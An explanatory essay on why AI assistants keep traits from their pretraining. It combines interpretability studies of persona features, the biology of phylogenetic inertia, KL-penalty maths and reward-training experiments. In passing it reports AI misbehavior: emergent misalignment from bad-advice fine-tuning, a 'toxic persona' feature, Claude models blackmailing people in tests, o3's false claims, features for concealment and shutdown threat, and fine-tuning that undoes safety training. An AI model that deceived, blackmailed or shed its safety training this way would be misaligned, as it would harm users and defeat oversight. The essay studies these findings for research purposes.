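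$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how active that feature is. For any one token, nearly all the $a_i$ are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is most active. They then test whether it affects behavior by "steering" the model, which means adding a multiple of $d_i$ to the activations, or subtracting one, as it generates text.

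Dictionaries of features learned from a base model usually still work, though not perfectly, on the assistant trained from it, which suggests that post-training leaves most of the network's concepts in place. Marks and colleagues also list features that respond both to characters in stories and to the assistant's own situation. One feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active when the assistant fails to reveal something it knows and when a character hides their thoughts. Another, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is active on descriptions of people panicking and when the assistant faces a threat of shutdown. In a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues, features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm were strongly active on text in which people displayed those traits, and adding the features to the activations made the assistant display the same traits.

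### Villains in the pretraining text

Wang and colleagues used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice and measured how much each feature's average activity changed on 44 test prompts. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled its misalignment.

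The strongest of the ten features was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed the bad behavior in the misaligned models. Several of the others related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned such characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplified them, because a malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice.

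Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with the strongest feature they found, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning on harmful advice had produced them at most 35% of the time. In three of the models, they also tried features chosen at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted most, which almost never had any such effect.

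Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated the harmful features most. Many of these documents were about fictional villains, domination or coercive control, and others were mocking or cynical opinion pieces. The search can't establish that the models learned the features from such documents. The models' developers haven't disclosed their pretraining data, so the researchers had to search an open collection instead, and they didn't pretrain any model with the documents removed.

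Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, even after some cleanup. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and nearly a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents produced a rate of 10.4%, with fewer incoherent answers. Pairs based on random documents produced only 4.0% in the same model. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. They raise the possibility that the pairs attached an existing persona to the assistant role without teaching the model anything new about villains. On this view, a model learns the villain character in pretraining, but something in later training has to connect that character to the assistant.

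Both studies trained a finished assistant a little further, so they don't directly show what happened when developers first turned the base model into that assistant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might change a network enough to require other tools.

According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and called them persona vectors. The same direction was involved whether a prompt or further training brought out the trait, which fits the idea that training selects a character much as an instruction does. The direction for evil could also be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which were active on pretraining text containing examples of each.

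### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the assistant's normal character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Five prompts for each role and 240 questions gave 1,200 responses per role. After discarding responses that didn't express the role, they averaged the activations in a middle layer to get a vector for each role, then found the directions in which these vectors varied most.

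In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the assistant's default character was 0.03 from the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default assistant's average activations and the average for all the roles. Steering toward the assistant's end reinforced helpful and harmless behavior. Steering away made the models more likely to identify as something else, and steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

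Lu and colleagues ran the same analysis on Gemma's base model and found nearly identical directions. They infer that the model probably inherited these distinctions between characters from its pretraining text. However, the base model processed responses the assistant had written instead of writing its own, so some of the agreement may come from the shared text. The test shows that the base model already distinguished these characters in much the same way as the assistant, but not that it would have played them the same way.

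Steering base models gives more direct evidence, because the base model itself produces the text. Lu and colleagues found that steering pretrained models along the axis mainly promoted helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, and inhibited spiritual ones. This is a good candidate for homology, because a direction that separated helpful professionals from other people in the base model now separates the assistant from other characters. Post-training seems to have made the assistant end of this direction the default. Lu and colleagues think it holds the model there only loosely, since emotional conversations and questions about the model's own workings often moved it away.

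### Features that post-training adds

Some features do seem to be new. Researchers can look for them with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in the base model, the feature appears to belong to the assistant alone. Minder and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Most of the features that seemed unique to the chat model were artifacts under the usual training method, but most were genuine under another method, BatchTopK.

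According to Marks and colleagues, features specific to post-trained models made up under 1% of the total in one study. These features often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers between conversation turns. They seem to be concentrated where an assistant has to do something that a base model rarely does. Such a small share could still have a large influence on behavior, since a few refusal features might affect the answer to every dangerous request. Post-training can also affect text outside the assistant's replies. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted coin flips that would lead to the tasks it preferred.

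The figure of 1% may also be too low. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, leading researchers to overestimate their share. Some of the methods make this worse. An autoencoder trained only on pretraining text, like the one Wang and colleagues used, will tend to miss features that first appear in post-training. Vetter and colleagues similarly note that their comparison only identifies which existing features became more or less active.

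A feature learned in pretraining can also contribute to a new behavior. A base model may have a feature for flattery because people flatter each other in its pretraining text, yet it may seldom flatter anyone when it continues a document. If reward then makes that feature more active, the assistant has inherited the ability to flatter, but it flatters users because of the reward.

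## Phylogenetic inertia: why a trait can outlast its usefulness

The weka, a flightless bird from New Zealand, still has wings. Before people arrived, New Zealand had no native mammals except bats, so many of its birds no longer had to fly away from predators. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, an introduction to the philosophy of biology, call the weka's wings vestiges of its old adaptations. Biologists often attribute such vestiges to phylogenetic inertia, meaning that the trait lags behind what selection now favors because the lineage started from a different form.

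The paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson wrote in 1944 that species take time to respond to selection. By inertia he meant "lag in following a shifting optimum". The review *Phylogenetic comparative methods for studying adaptation* (Pienaar, Bartoszek and colleagues, 2025) quotes this phrase at the start. In *Sociobiology* (1975), Edward O. Wilson used the term more broadly, for the deep properties of a population that make its evolution easier or harder to deflect. Usage became so loose that Burt (2001) proposed standard definitions in *Evolutionary stasis, constraint and other terminology describing evolutionary patterns*. Burt took the meaning of inertia from physics, so that a trait has inertia if it stays the same when no net force acts on it. Simpson's lag, by contrast, occurs while selection is moving a trait toward a new optimum. Later biologists found ways to measure this lag.

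### Resemblance and lag

If every species in a group has a trait, they presumably inherited it, but that doesn't show that inertia preserved it. In *Testing for Phylogenetic Signal in Comparative Data*, Blomberg, Garland and Ives (2003) repeated a warning that Blomberg and Garland had given a year earlier, that resemblance among relatives is a pattern whose cause can't be inferred from the resemblance alone. They call the pattern *phylogenetic signal*, partly to avoid the word "inertia".

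Phylogenetic signal can arise even if nothing resists change. Suppose that body size changes at random along every branch of a family tree. Two species that split a million years ago have had less time to diverge than two that split fifty million years ago, so close relatives will be more alike on average. Blomberg and colleagues found significant signal in 92% of the traits they tested on trees with 20 or more species. They also found less signal in behavior than in body size or anatomy. They doubted that anyone could estimate inertia from comparisons between species alone, although they cited some work that might prove them wrong.

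*A Comparative Method for Studying Adaptation to a Randomly Evolving Environment* (Hansen, Pienaar and Orzack, 2008) uses *inertia* only for slowness in adapting to a specific optimum, the trait value that selection favors in a given way of life. Relatives may be alike because they all lag behind their optimum, or because they live in similar conditions and have adapted to them perfectly well.

A female fig wasp lays her eggs by pushing a tube, the ovipositor, down the style of a fig flower, so the tube has to suit the style's length, which is about 0.5 mm in some figs and 1.25 mm in others. When Pienaar and colleagues assumed a single optimal length for all the wasps, they estimated that ovipositors would take 6.3 million years to evolve halfway to it. When they let the optimum depend on the length of the host's styles, the estimate fell to about 50,000 years, in a group whose common ancestor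 lived some 75 million years ago. Related wasps have similar ovipositors mainly because they pollinate similar figs.

Frogs seem to show a real lag in adaptation. Pienaar and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Moen and colleagues of 167 frog species in ten kinds of habitat. Frogs that live in similar places on different continents have similar bodies, but the match is imperfect. For traits used in movement, much of the mismatch seems to come from species that moved to a new habitat and have not finished adapting to it.

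Assistants built from the same base model also resemble each other, which is how PhyloLM can group them into families. This resemblance is called phylogenetic signal, and it could arise either because the assistants are all slow to lose traits inherited from that model or because they were trained with similar rewards.

### Time and selection

Lang, Sober and Strier use a small table to show when to expect inertia. They start with an ancestor that had some trait. Its descendant has had either little time to change or a lot, and during that time selection has either favored the trait or opposed it.

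If little time has passed and selection favors the trait, the descendant will very probably have it, and both causes contribute. If little time has passed and selection acts against the trait, the descendant will probably still have it because selection hasn't finished removing it, which is inertia in Simpson's sense. After a long time, the descendant should have the trait if selection favors it, whatever the ancestor was like, and should have lost it if selection acts against it.

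So a trait sometimes persists because of both inertia and selection. Orzack and Sober (2001), in *Adaptation, Phylogenetic Inertia, and the Method of Controlled Comparisons*, quote an objection to the obvious view that most land vertebrates have four legs because four legs are the best design. The objection is that these animals descend from fish that already had four fins. The fins show that the arrangement is older than life on land, but selection may still have helped to keep it since.

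The table leaves out a trait that selection neither favors nor opposes. Such a trait may decay, because mutations will damage it and selection won't remove them. Sterelny and Griffiths note that this often happens. Cave-dwelling animals gradually lose their eyes, and flightless birds lose their flight muscles. But other traits with no obvious use last for hundreds of millions of years. All crustaceans, for example, have fused head segments, however they live.

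A trait may outlast its usefulness because later parts of the body depend on it. An embryo builds each new structure on existing ones, so a mutation that disturbs an ancient step is likely to disrupt whatever comes after it. The philosopher William Wimsatt calls this generative entrenchment. It can't be the whole explanation, because some sea urchins and amphibians have drastically changed how they develop and still reach the usual adult form. Sterelny and Griffiths also mention chance and selection against change. The absence of selection therefore predicts very little unless we also know how often random changes affect the trait and how much else depends on it.

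### How quickly a trait catches up

"Little time" and "much time" are vague, and a trait that evolves quickly may need only a short time to catch up. To measure the lag, Pienaar and colleagues use an equation called the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which Hansen applied to this problem in 1997:

$$dy = -\alpha(y - \theta)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here $y$ is the present value of the trait, $dy$ is its change over a very short time $dt$, and $\theta$ is the optimum. The rate of adaptation is $\alpha$, which can't be negative. Because of the minus sign, the term $-\alpha(y-\theta)$ pulls the trait toward the optimum, and it pulls harder the further away the trait is. The last term adds random changes, where $dW$ averages zero and $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the changes. In biology these changes stand for all unmeasured factors, including other selection pressures and chance.

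Without the nudges, a trait that starts at $y_0$ follows a simple curve:

$$y(t) = \theta + (y_0 - \theta)\,e^{-\alpha t}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\alpha}$$

The half-life $t_{1/2}$ is the time the trait takes to cover half the distance to the optimum. It is the same whether the distance is large or small. If $\alpha$ is zero, the half-life is infinite and the trait has no tendency to approach the optimum.

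Time can be measured in years or in training steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a model's replies open with a compliment, that further training favors a rate of 10%, and that the gap between the two has a half-life of 1,000 steps. The rate is 35% after 1,000 steps, 22.5% after 2,000 and about 16% after 3,000. Closing nine tenths of the gap takes about 3,300 steps. Someone who tested the model only at step 2,000 would find more than twice as many compliments as the training favors, and might wrongly conclude that the training had encouraged them.

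Lag also distorts comparisons across many species. Suppose the optimum depends on some feature of the environment, such as the length of fig styles, and that this feature itself wanders over time. Hansen and colleagues show that the slope one observes between trait and environment is then the true slope multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha t}}{\alpha t}$$

where $t$ is the age of the group. If the half-life is as long as the group is old, this factor is only 0.28. If the half-life is a tenth of the group's age, it is 0.86. A weak relation may therefore mean that the environment has little effect on the optimum, or that it has a large effect and the species are far behind. Similarly, if assistants' behavior tracked their developers' rewards only loosely, that wouldn't show that the rewards were unimportant.

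The half-life measures the lag but doesn't identify its cause, because different causes can produce the same half-life. Selection is often strong and most traits vary enough to respond, so Pienaar and colleagues think that a species with a fixed optimum would usually reach it within a few hundred generations. A lag of millions of years needs some other explanation. The optimum may keep moving, or the trait may belong to a network of parts that have to fit together, so that it can change only a little before the others must adjust. For a few traits, such as the stability of some proteins, selection may be very weak.

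Estimates are also rough. Hansen and colleagues warn that a half-life may not differ significantly from zero even when the best estimate indicates substantial inertia, and they advise reporting the full range of values the data support. Developers have an easier job than biologists because they can save copies of a model during training and measure the habit in each one, while biologists usually have only the living species at the tips of the tree.

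### Whether inertia explains persistence

Some biologists and philosophers think that inertia explains much less than its name suggests. In *Phylogenetic Inertia and Darwin's Higher Law*, Shanahan (2011) argues that inertia and selection are not alternatives, because inertia is simply an expected effect of selection. The title refers to a passage in the *Origin* where Darwin attributes the basic plan shared by animals of one class, whatever their habits, to common descent. But he thought that adaptation by natural selection was the "higher law", because the shared plan was made up of earlier adaptations that later species had inherited.

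Most inherited biological traits seem to come from earlier natural selection, but this explanation fits language models less well. Natural selection shaped both an ancestor's wings and its descendant's wings, so one kind of process explains the original trait and its later change. A base model's habits come from predicting text, not from reward for good answers. If reward training then takes a long time to remove a habit, the slowness is a fact about that training, but the habit still came from pretraining.

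Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman raised a different objection in 1993, arguing that a trait's persistence usually needs its own selective explanation. Mutation keeps producing alternatives, so if the old version is still the most common after a very long time, selection has probably been removing the others. *Adaptive Evolution*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press book, makes a similar point about traits that last while one species splits into several. Their survival could be evidence that selection maintains them in more than one lineage, and it isn't evidence against selection. Reeve and Sherman also preferred to define a trait's function by what it does now because they doubted that biologists could reconstruct evolutionary history accurately, as Sterelny and Griffiths explain.

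The argument from mutation is a good one for animals but much weaker for language models, whose parameters stay the same until training changes them. A habit that reward neither favors nor opposes can therefore survive without anything maintaining it. Burt's physical sense of inertia fits a model better than it fits an animal. But training for one purpose can also change other behavior, as it did in the experiment with archaic bird names. So if a habit survived a very long and varied post-training, it would be reasonable to suspect that something was maintaining it.

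Griffiths (1996), in *The Historical Turn in the Study of Adaptation*, treats the nature of phylogenetic inertia as unsettled despite better methods, particularly the question of how far a trait's persistence needs an adaptive explanation. The cave animals and the crustaceans suggest that there is no general answer, since some unused traits vanish and others stay. Biologists have to find out why in each case.

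### Testing one cause while controlling for the other

Orzack and Sober accept that inertia and selection can act together, and conclude that a test of either must control for the other. They begin with a joke from Wittgenstein about a man who doubts a newspaper report and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Suppose ten species of bear live in cold places and have long fur, while ten live in warm places and have short fur. If all the cold-climate bears inherited long fur from one ancestor that also lived in the cold, then, like copies of the same newspaper, those ten species are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten that fur length is an adaptation to climate.

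To test for selection, one can compare lineages that started from the same state but have different optima. Suppose two lineages start at 60, one with an optimum of 10 and the other with an optimum of 90. Without noise, they reach 35 and 75 after one half-life, and the gap must come from selection because they started at the same value. To test for inertia, one can instead compare lineages that have the same optimum but started from different states. If two lineages with an optimum of 10 start at 60 and 20, they reach 35 and 15 after one half-life. Selection moves both toward the same value, so the remaining gap of 20 is inherited. The gap was 40 at the start and halves with each half-life.

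In *Assessing Current Adaptation and Phylogenetic Inertia as Explanations of Trait Evolution* (2005), Hansen and Orzack extended the method from traits that are present or absent to traits that vary continuously. They applied it to the sex ratio of fig wasps' offspring, and their analysis suggests that both current adaptation and inertia influence it. The later study of ovipositors found almost no lag. Inertia is therefore a property of particular traits, and the same is probably true of assistants, so it would make little sense to describe an assistant as a whole as mostly inherited or mostly trained.

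Controlling for ancestry can also hide real adaptation. Across wasp species, ovipositor length has a correlation of 0.90 with the style length of the fig flowers. A 2018 analysis found a correlation of 0.55 after correcting for the family trees of both wasps and figs, assuming that the traits changed at random. Pienaar and colleagues think that this correction removed real adaptation, because related wasps tend to face similar flowers. Similarly, subtracting everything that sister assistants have in common, and attributing only the rest to reward, would remove real effects of reward if the assistants' developers had used similar rewards.

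Even good comparisons may not identify the mechanism. Lauder, Leroi and Rose (1993), in *Adaptations and History*, point out that traits often share genes, so selection on one can change another, and a single pattern across species may fit many explanations. The problem is worst for a trait that arose only once. Leroi and colleagues (1994) disputed that biologists could identify adaptations from family trees, performance and environments without measuring selection. Researchers who train their own models can often measure selection more directly, by scoring two versions of an answer with the reward they used and seeing which scores higher. They can also run controlled comparisons, giving different base models the same post-training or the same base model different post-training. Cross-tuning, in which two base models get each other's fine-tuning data, combines both comparisons.

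### From species to assistants

For a language model, the time in Lang, Sober and Strier's table becomes the amount of relevant post-training, and selection becomes the direction of the reward. The base model takes the place of the ancestor that had the trait. With a column for the case they left out, the expectations look like this:

| | Reward favors the behavior | Reward is indifferent | Reward opposes the behavior |
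|---|---|---|---|
| **Little relevant post-training** | Present, with both causes contributing | Present by inheritance | Probably still present, as a lag |
| **Much relevant post-training** | Present, and reward would probably have produced it anyway | Uncertain, since other training may have altered it | Rare or gone |

Warmth in Claude probably belongs at the lower left, since Anthropic trains for it. The shopkeeper's blazer is harder to place, but it most likely belongs somewhere in the top row, because few training conversations can have involved an assistant promising to deliver snacks. Nobody outside Anthropic knows, though, whether a reward for honesty about being an AI discouraged it.

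This table depends on which training counts as *relevant*. Training on a million mathematics problems may take a great deal of computing and have little effect on how an assistant talks to a grieving user. Or it may have some effect, just as training on bird names changed a model's answer about the number of US states. The number of training steps is therefore at best a rough measure of time, and deciding how much training was relevant by checking whether the habit had gone would be circular.

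The direction of reward also has to mean what the reward actually favored, which may differ from what the developers wanted. If judges did reward o3's excuses, for example, its false claim about a laptop was in line with the reward. This version of Reeve and Sherman's objection does apply to models: before calling a behavior a leftover, one should check that nothing is maintaining it. When a habit appears at the lower right of the table, where it should be rare or gone, an unnoticed reward is one of the first things to look for. Alternatively, some feature of the training may protect the habit from a reward that does oppose it.

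The analogy is inexact in several ways. Natural selection requires a population of organisms that vary and reproduce, whereas a model in training is a single set of parameters that an algorithm adjusts. Reinforcement learning that compares a group of responses looks a little like selection among variants, but the responses don't reproduce. Instead, the algorithm updates the one model that wrote them, and an update prompted by one response can change the model's answers to quite different questions.

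The equation also fits imperfectly. In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a trait moves fastest when it is furthest from its optimum, but in the box-of-chocolates experiment of Clay and colleagues, the models that started furthest from the rewarded line never learned it. Rewards also don't usually have an optimum in the middle. If a judge always prefers a reply with a compliment, the reward is highest when every reply has one. A target of 10% makes more sense for demonstrations, which aren't a form of selection, because the model is learning to match how often the examples contain compliments.

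Developers can also change the target. Environments change too, but a company can reverse what it rewards in an afternoon, and may do so several times while training one model. Pienaar and colleagues account for such changes by treating the expected trait as a weighted average of the ancestral state and every optimum the lineage has had, with more weight on the recent ones. Suppose the developers in the compliment example stop at step 2,000, when the rate is 22.5%, and decide that 40% would be friendlier. After another 1,000 steps, the rate is 31.25%. The base model's 60% now has a weight of one eighth, the old target of 10% has three eighths, and the new target of 40% has a half. The rate matches none of the three, and someone who knew only the final target would see too few compliments and would not guess that the base model had produced too many.

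A species keeps evolving as long as it survives, so a lag is usually temporary. But a model's parameters normally stop changing when its developers release it. If they release the model at this point, the rate will stay near 31% in similar conversations for as long as anyone uses that version.

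## How inherited behavior survives reward training

The assistant in the last example gave compliments at the wrong rate because its developers stopped training early. But some inherited behavior would survive even if training never stopped, because developers often penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. Other behavior survives because training doesn't cover it, and some disappears but returns when later training disturbs the model.

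### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning aims for a high average reward minus a charge for leaving the starting distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that response. The starting model gives the response a probability of $\pi_0(y \mid x)$, and the model in training gives it $\pi(y \mid x)$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference.

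Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain which distribution gets the best possible score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still needs scaling to make the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents, with a whole sequence of steps in place of a single response.

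Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a belief based on evidence. The starting model is the prior belief about what to write, and the reward is the evidence. A small $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight.

Suppose that 20% of a model's replies to some prompt have a certain habit, and that these replies earn 1 point less than the others. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the habit change from 0.25 to

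$$0.25 \times e^{-1/0.5} \approx 0.25 \times 0.135 \approx 0.034$$

which is a probability of about 3%. If the habit makes no difference to the reward, the multiplier is 1 and the rate stays at 20%.

More training wouldn't push the habit below 3%, because 3% is the optimum. To reduce it to one reply in a thousand, the developers would need a reward difference of about 2.8 points or a smaller $\beta$. The optimum itself depends on the starting point, so this differs from inertia in Simpson's sense, where a trait lags behind its optimum but keeps approaching it.

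Clay and colleagues note that developers typically measure the penalty from a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations, not from the base model. The penalty therefore protects habits learned from the demonstrations as well as those inherited from pretraining.

Real training only approximates the formula. It usually stops before reaching the optimum, and according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. Some recipes have no penalty. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) omits it from the objective for GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each response with others in its group, while *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) includes it.

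Without the penalty, the best-scoring model gives only the highest-reward responses, an outcome Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. Enough training should then remove any habit that lowers the reward. A habit that doesn't affect the reward might survive, but nothing would keep its frequency at 20%. The formula also lets each response's probability change independently, whereas a real update to a network's parameters changes the probabilities of many responses at once.

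### Situations missing from post-training

Developers calculate rewards and penalties only for prompts that appear in training, so the model's behavior on other prompts changes only if it generalizes from the training prompts. Suppose a model jokes in 20% of its replies, both to homework questions and to people in mourning, and developers discourage the jokes only in homework replies. The rate for homework might fall to 3%. The rate for mourners could fall just as far, stay at 20% or end up somewhere in between.

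An experiment by Clay and colleagues gives some idea of how far the effects of training spread. They gave random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts to a version of the model OLMo 3 that had already learned from demonstrations. By step 400, its score on the arithmetic test GSM8K had fallen from 86% to about 32%. Its scores fell much less on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (from about 65% to 62%), and on a test of following instructions (from about 79% to 77%). When they used 10,000 mixed prompts instead, all three scores collapsed.

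The narrow training left most of the model's other behavior unchanged. But the experiments with archaic bird names and bad advice showed that narrow training can also change distant behavior, possibly because those examples carried information about what kind of character was speaking, which random rewards do not. An inherited behavior can therefore survive where post-training has a gap, but it may not. Such gaps may be especially common when a model trained mostly on conversations starts working as an agent, and one may partly explain why Claude models blackmailed people in tests.

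### Behavior that rarely comes up in training

Even with the right prompts, reward can only act on responses that the model produces, as in the box-of-chocolates experiment. The model that learned the line started out producing it in 3.5% of its responses, so a group of eight samples would include it about 25% of the time. The model that failed to learn it started at 0.5%, so a group of eight would include it only about 4% of the time.

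Reward training acts only on what the model does during training, so inherited behavior can survive it in two ways. Reward can't strengthen a better alternative that the model never tries, and it can't discourage an unwanted behavior that never appears. A behavior that appears once in a million replies would probably be absent from 100,000 training samples, yet it would appear about a thousand times in a billion replies to users.

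Researchers disagree about how strict the limit is. Many measure it with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. Clay and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when $k$ was small, but the base models caught up as $k$ increased. This suggests that the training mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

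*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this view with 29 arithmetic problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always picked its most likely next token, and got right afterward. When the researchers sampled randomly from the base model instead, it succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts and solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a common family of algorithms can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. It also cites measurements in which reinforcement learning barely changed the model's probabilities at most token positions.

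Some evidence points the other way. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The model solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training and 10.2% after training that rewarded only the correct final answer. When they gave partial credit for five intermediate results, the rate rose to 92.2%, and some of the solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution. A version of the model in which they had first suppressed the correct answer never recovered it, although with partial credit it relearned many of the steps.

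The experiment tested only one problem, which is a narrow basis for a general claim, and the unmodified model could already solve that problem occasionally. The result is stronger evidence that partial credit makes rare behavior easier to reach than that it creates new behavior. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that models learn nothing in standard training from problems they never solve, but argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can take a model beyond its base model's abilities. Longer training may also help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

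A model's success rate before reward training also only imperfectly predicts how much that training will improve it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) of OLMo 2 that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

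The amplification view looks right for short training with all-or-nothing rewards, but weaker for long training with partial credit. These experiments used fairly small models and mostly tested mathematics, so they don't settle what the much heavier post-training at leading companies can do. The debate matters less for ordinary social habits, because a base model already produces both flattering and blunt replies and reward can reinforce either. The need for a behavior to appear before reward can act on it matters more for rare behavior, which may never occur during training and so never be discouraged.

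### Return under further training

Inherited behavior can also return after post-training has reduced it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use *elasticity* to mean a fine-tuned model's tendency to revert toward its pretraining distribution when trained further. They distinguish resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, from rebound, a quick return to that distribution after post-training.

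To test for resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved every model at three points during training. They then trained the earlier copies on replies from the later ones, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier replies gave a lower loss (a smaller prediction error) in all 27 comparisons, though the differences ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229). But loss also depends on how predictable the replies are, so if the earlier copies wrote more predictable text, training on it would give a lower loss even without any pull toward pretraining.

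To test for rebound, researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favorable film reviews or safe replies), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones (unfavorable reviews or unsafe replies). Models that had seen more positive examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. In all the models, scores fell steeply and then leveled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

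Some of this would happen without elasticity. The negative examples set a low target, so a model with a higher score starts further from it and should fall faster, as in the equation for lag. This doesn't explain the more interesting result, that the models with the most positive training ended up lowest. The negative examples also taught the behavior that the researchers measured, so a return to pretraining is hard to separate from new learning. Neutral data would make a cleaner test, and Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training.

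One theory is that a little new training changes a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Similarly, when two springs are joined end to end, the same force stretches the weaker one further. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment training, the model's fit to the alignment data would change about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. However, the proof assumes that the model learns all the data together, whereas developers train on one dataset after another. The experiments also all used example answers rather than reward, so they don't show that habits from reinforcement learning are as fragile as habits learned from examples.

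Clay and colleagues found that OLMo 3 withstood random rewards for longer when it had more post-training. They gave random rewards on mixed prompts to three versions of the model: the base model, a version trained on demonstrations, and a version that also had preference training. The models' predictions eventually became much less certain, but later in each successive version. Random rewards disturb a model differently from negative examples, so this result doesn't contradict elasticity, but it does suggest that more post-training doesn't necessarily make a model more fragile in general.

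Differences between starting models can also survive the same later training. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked models what a speaker would say about things like an acquaintance's bad cake, and used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained two starting models with every combination of two feedback datasets and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to affect the result more than the feedback data or the method. Both starting models had already been through instruction training, so the lasting differences may come from that as well as from pretraining.

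### Random rewards and better mathematics

A behavior can become more common during reward training even when the reward does not favor it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a case of this in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500. It solved 49.4% of them before the training. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding responses at random, with a 50% chance for each, raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

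Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for the Llama and OLMo 2 models in the study, and made some of them worse. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to habits from pretraining. Before the reward training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

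They also tested whether the code itself helped. When they made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the scores of all the Llama and OLMo 2 models they tried it on. They suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data contained many solutions with code. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes pretraining data that included extensive synthetic mathematics generated by an earlier model, Qwen2-Math. The base model may therefore have learned to use code partly from another model's output.

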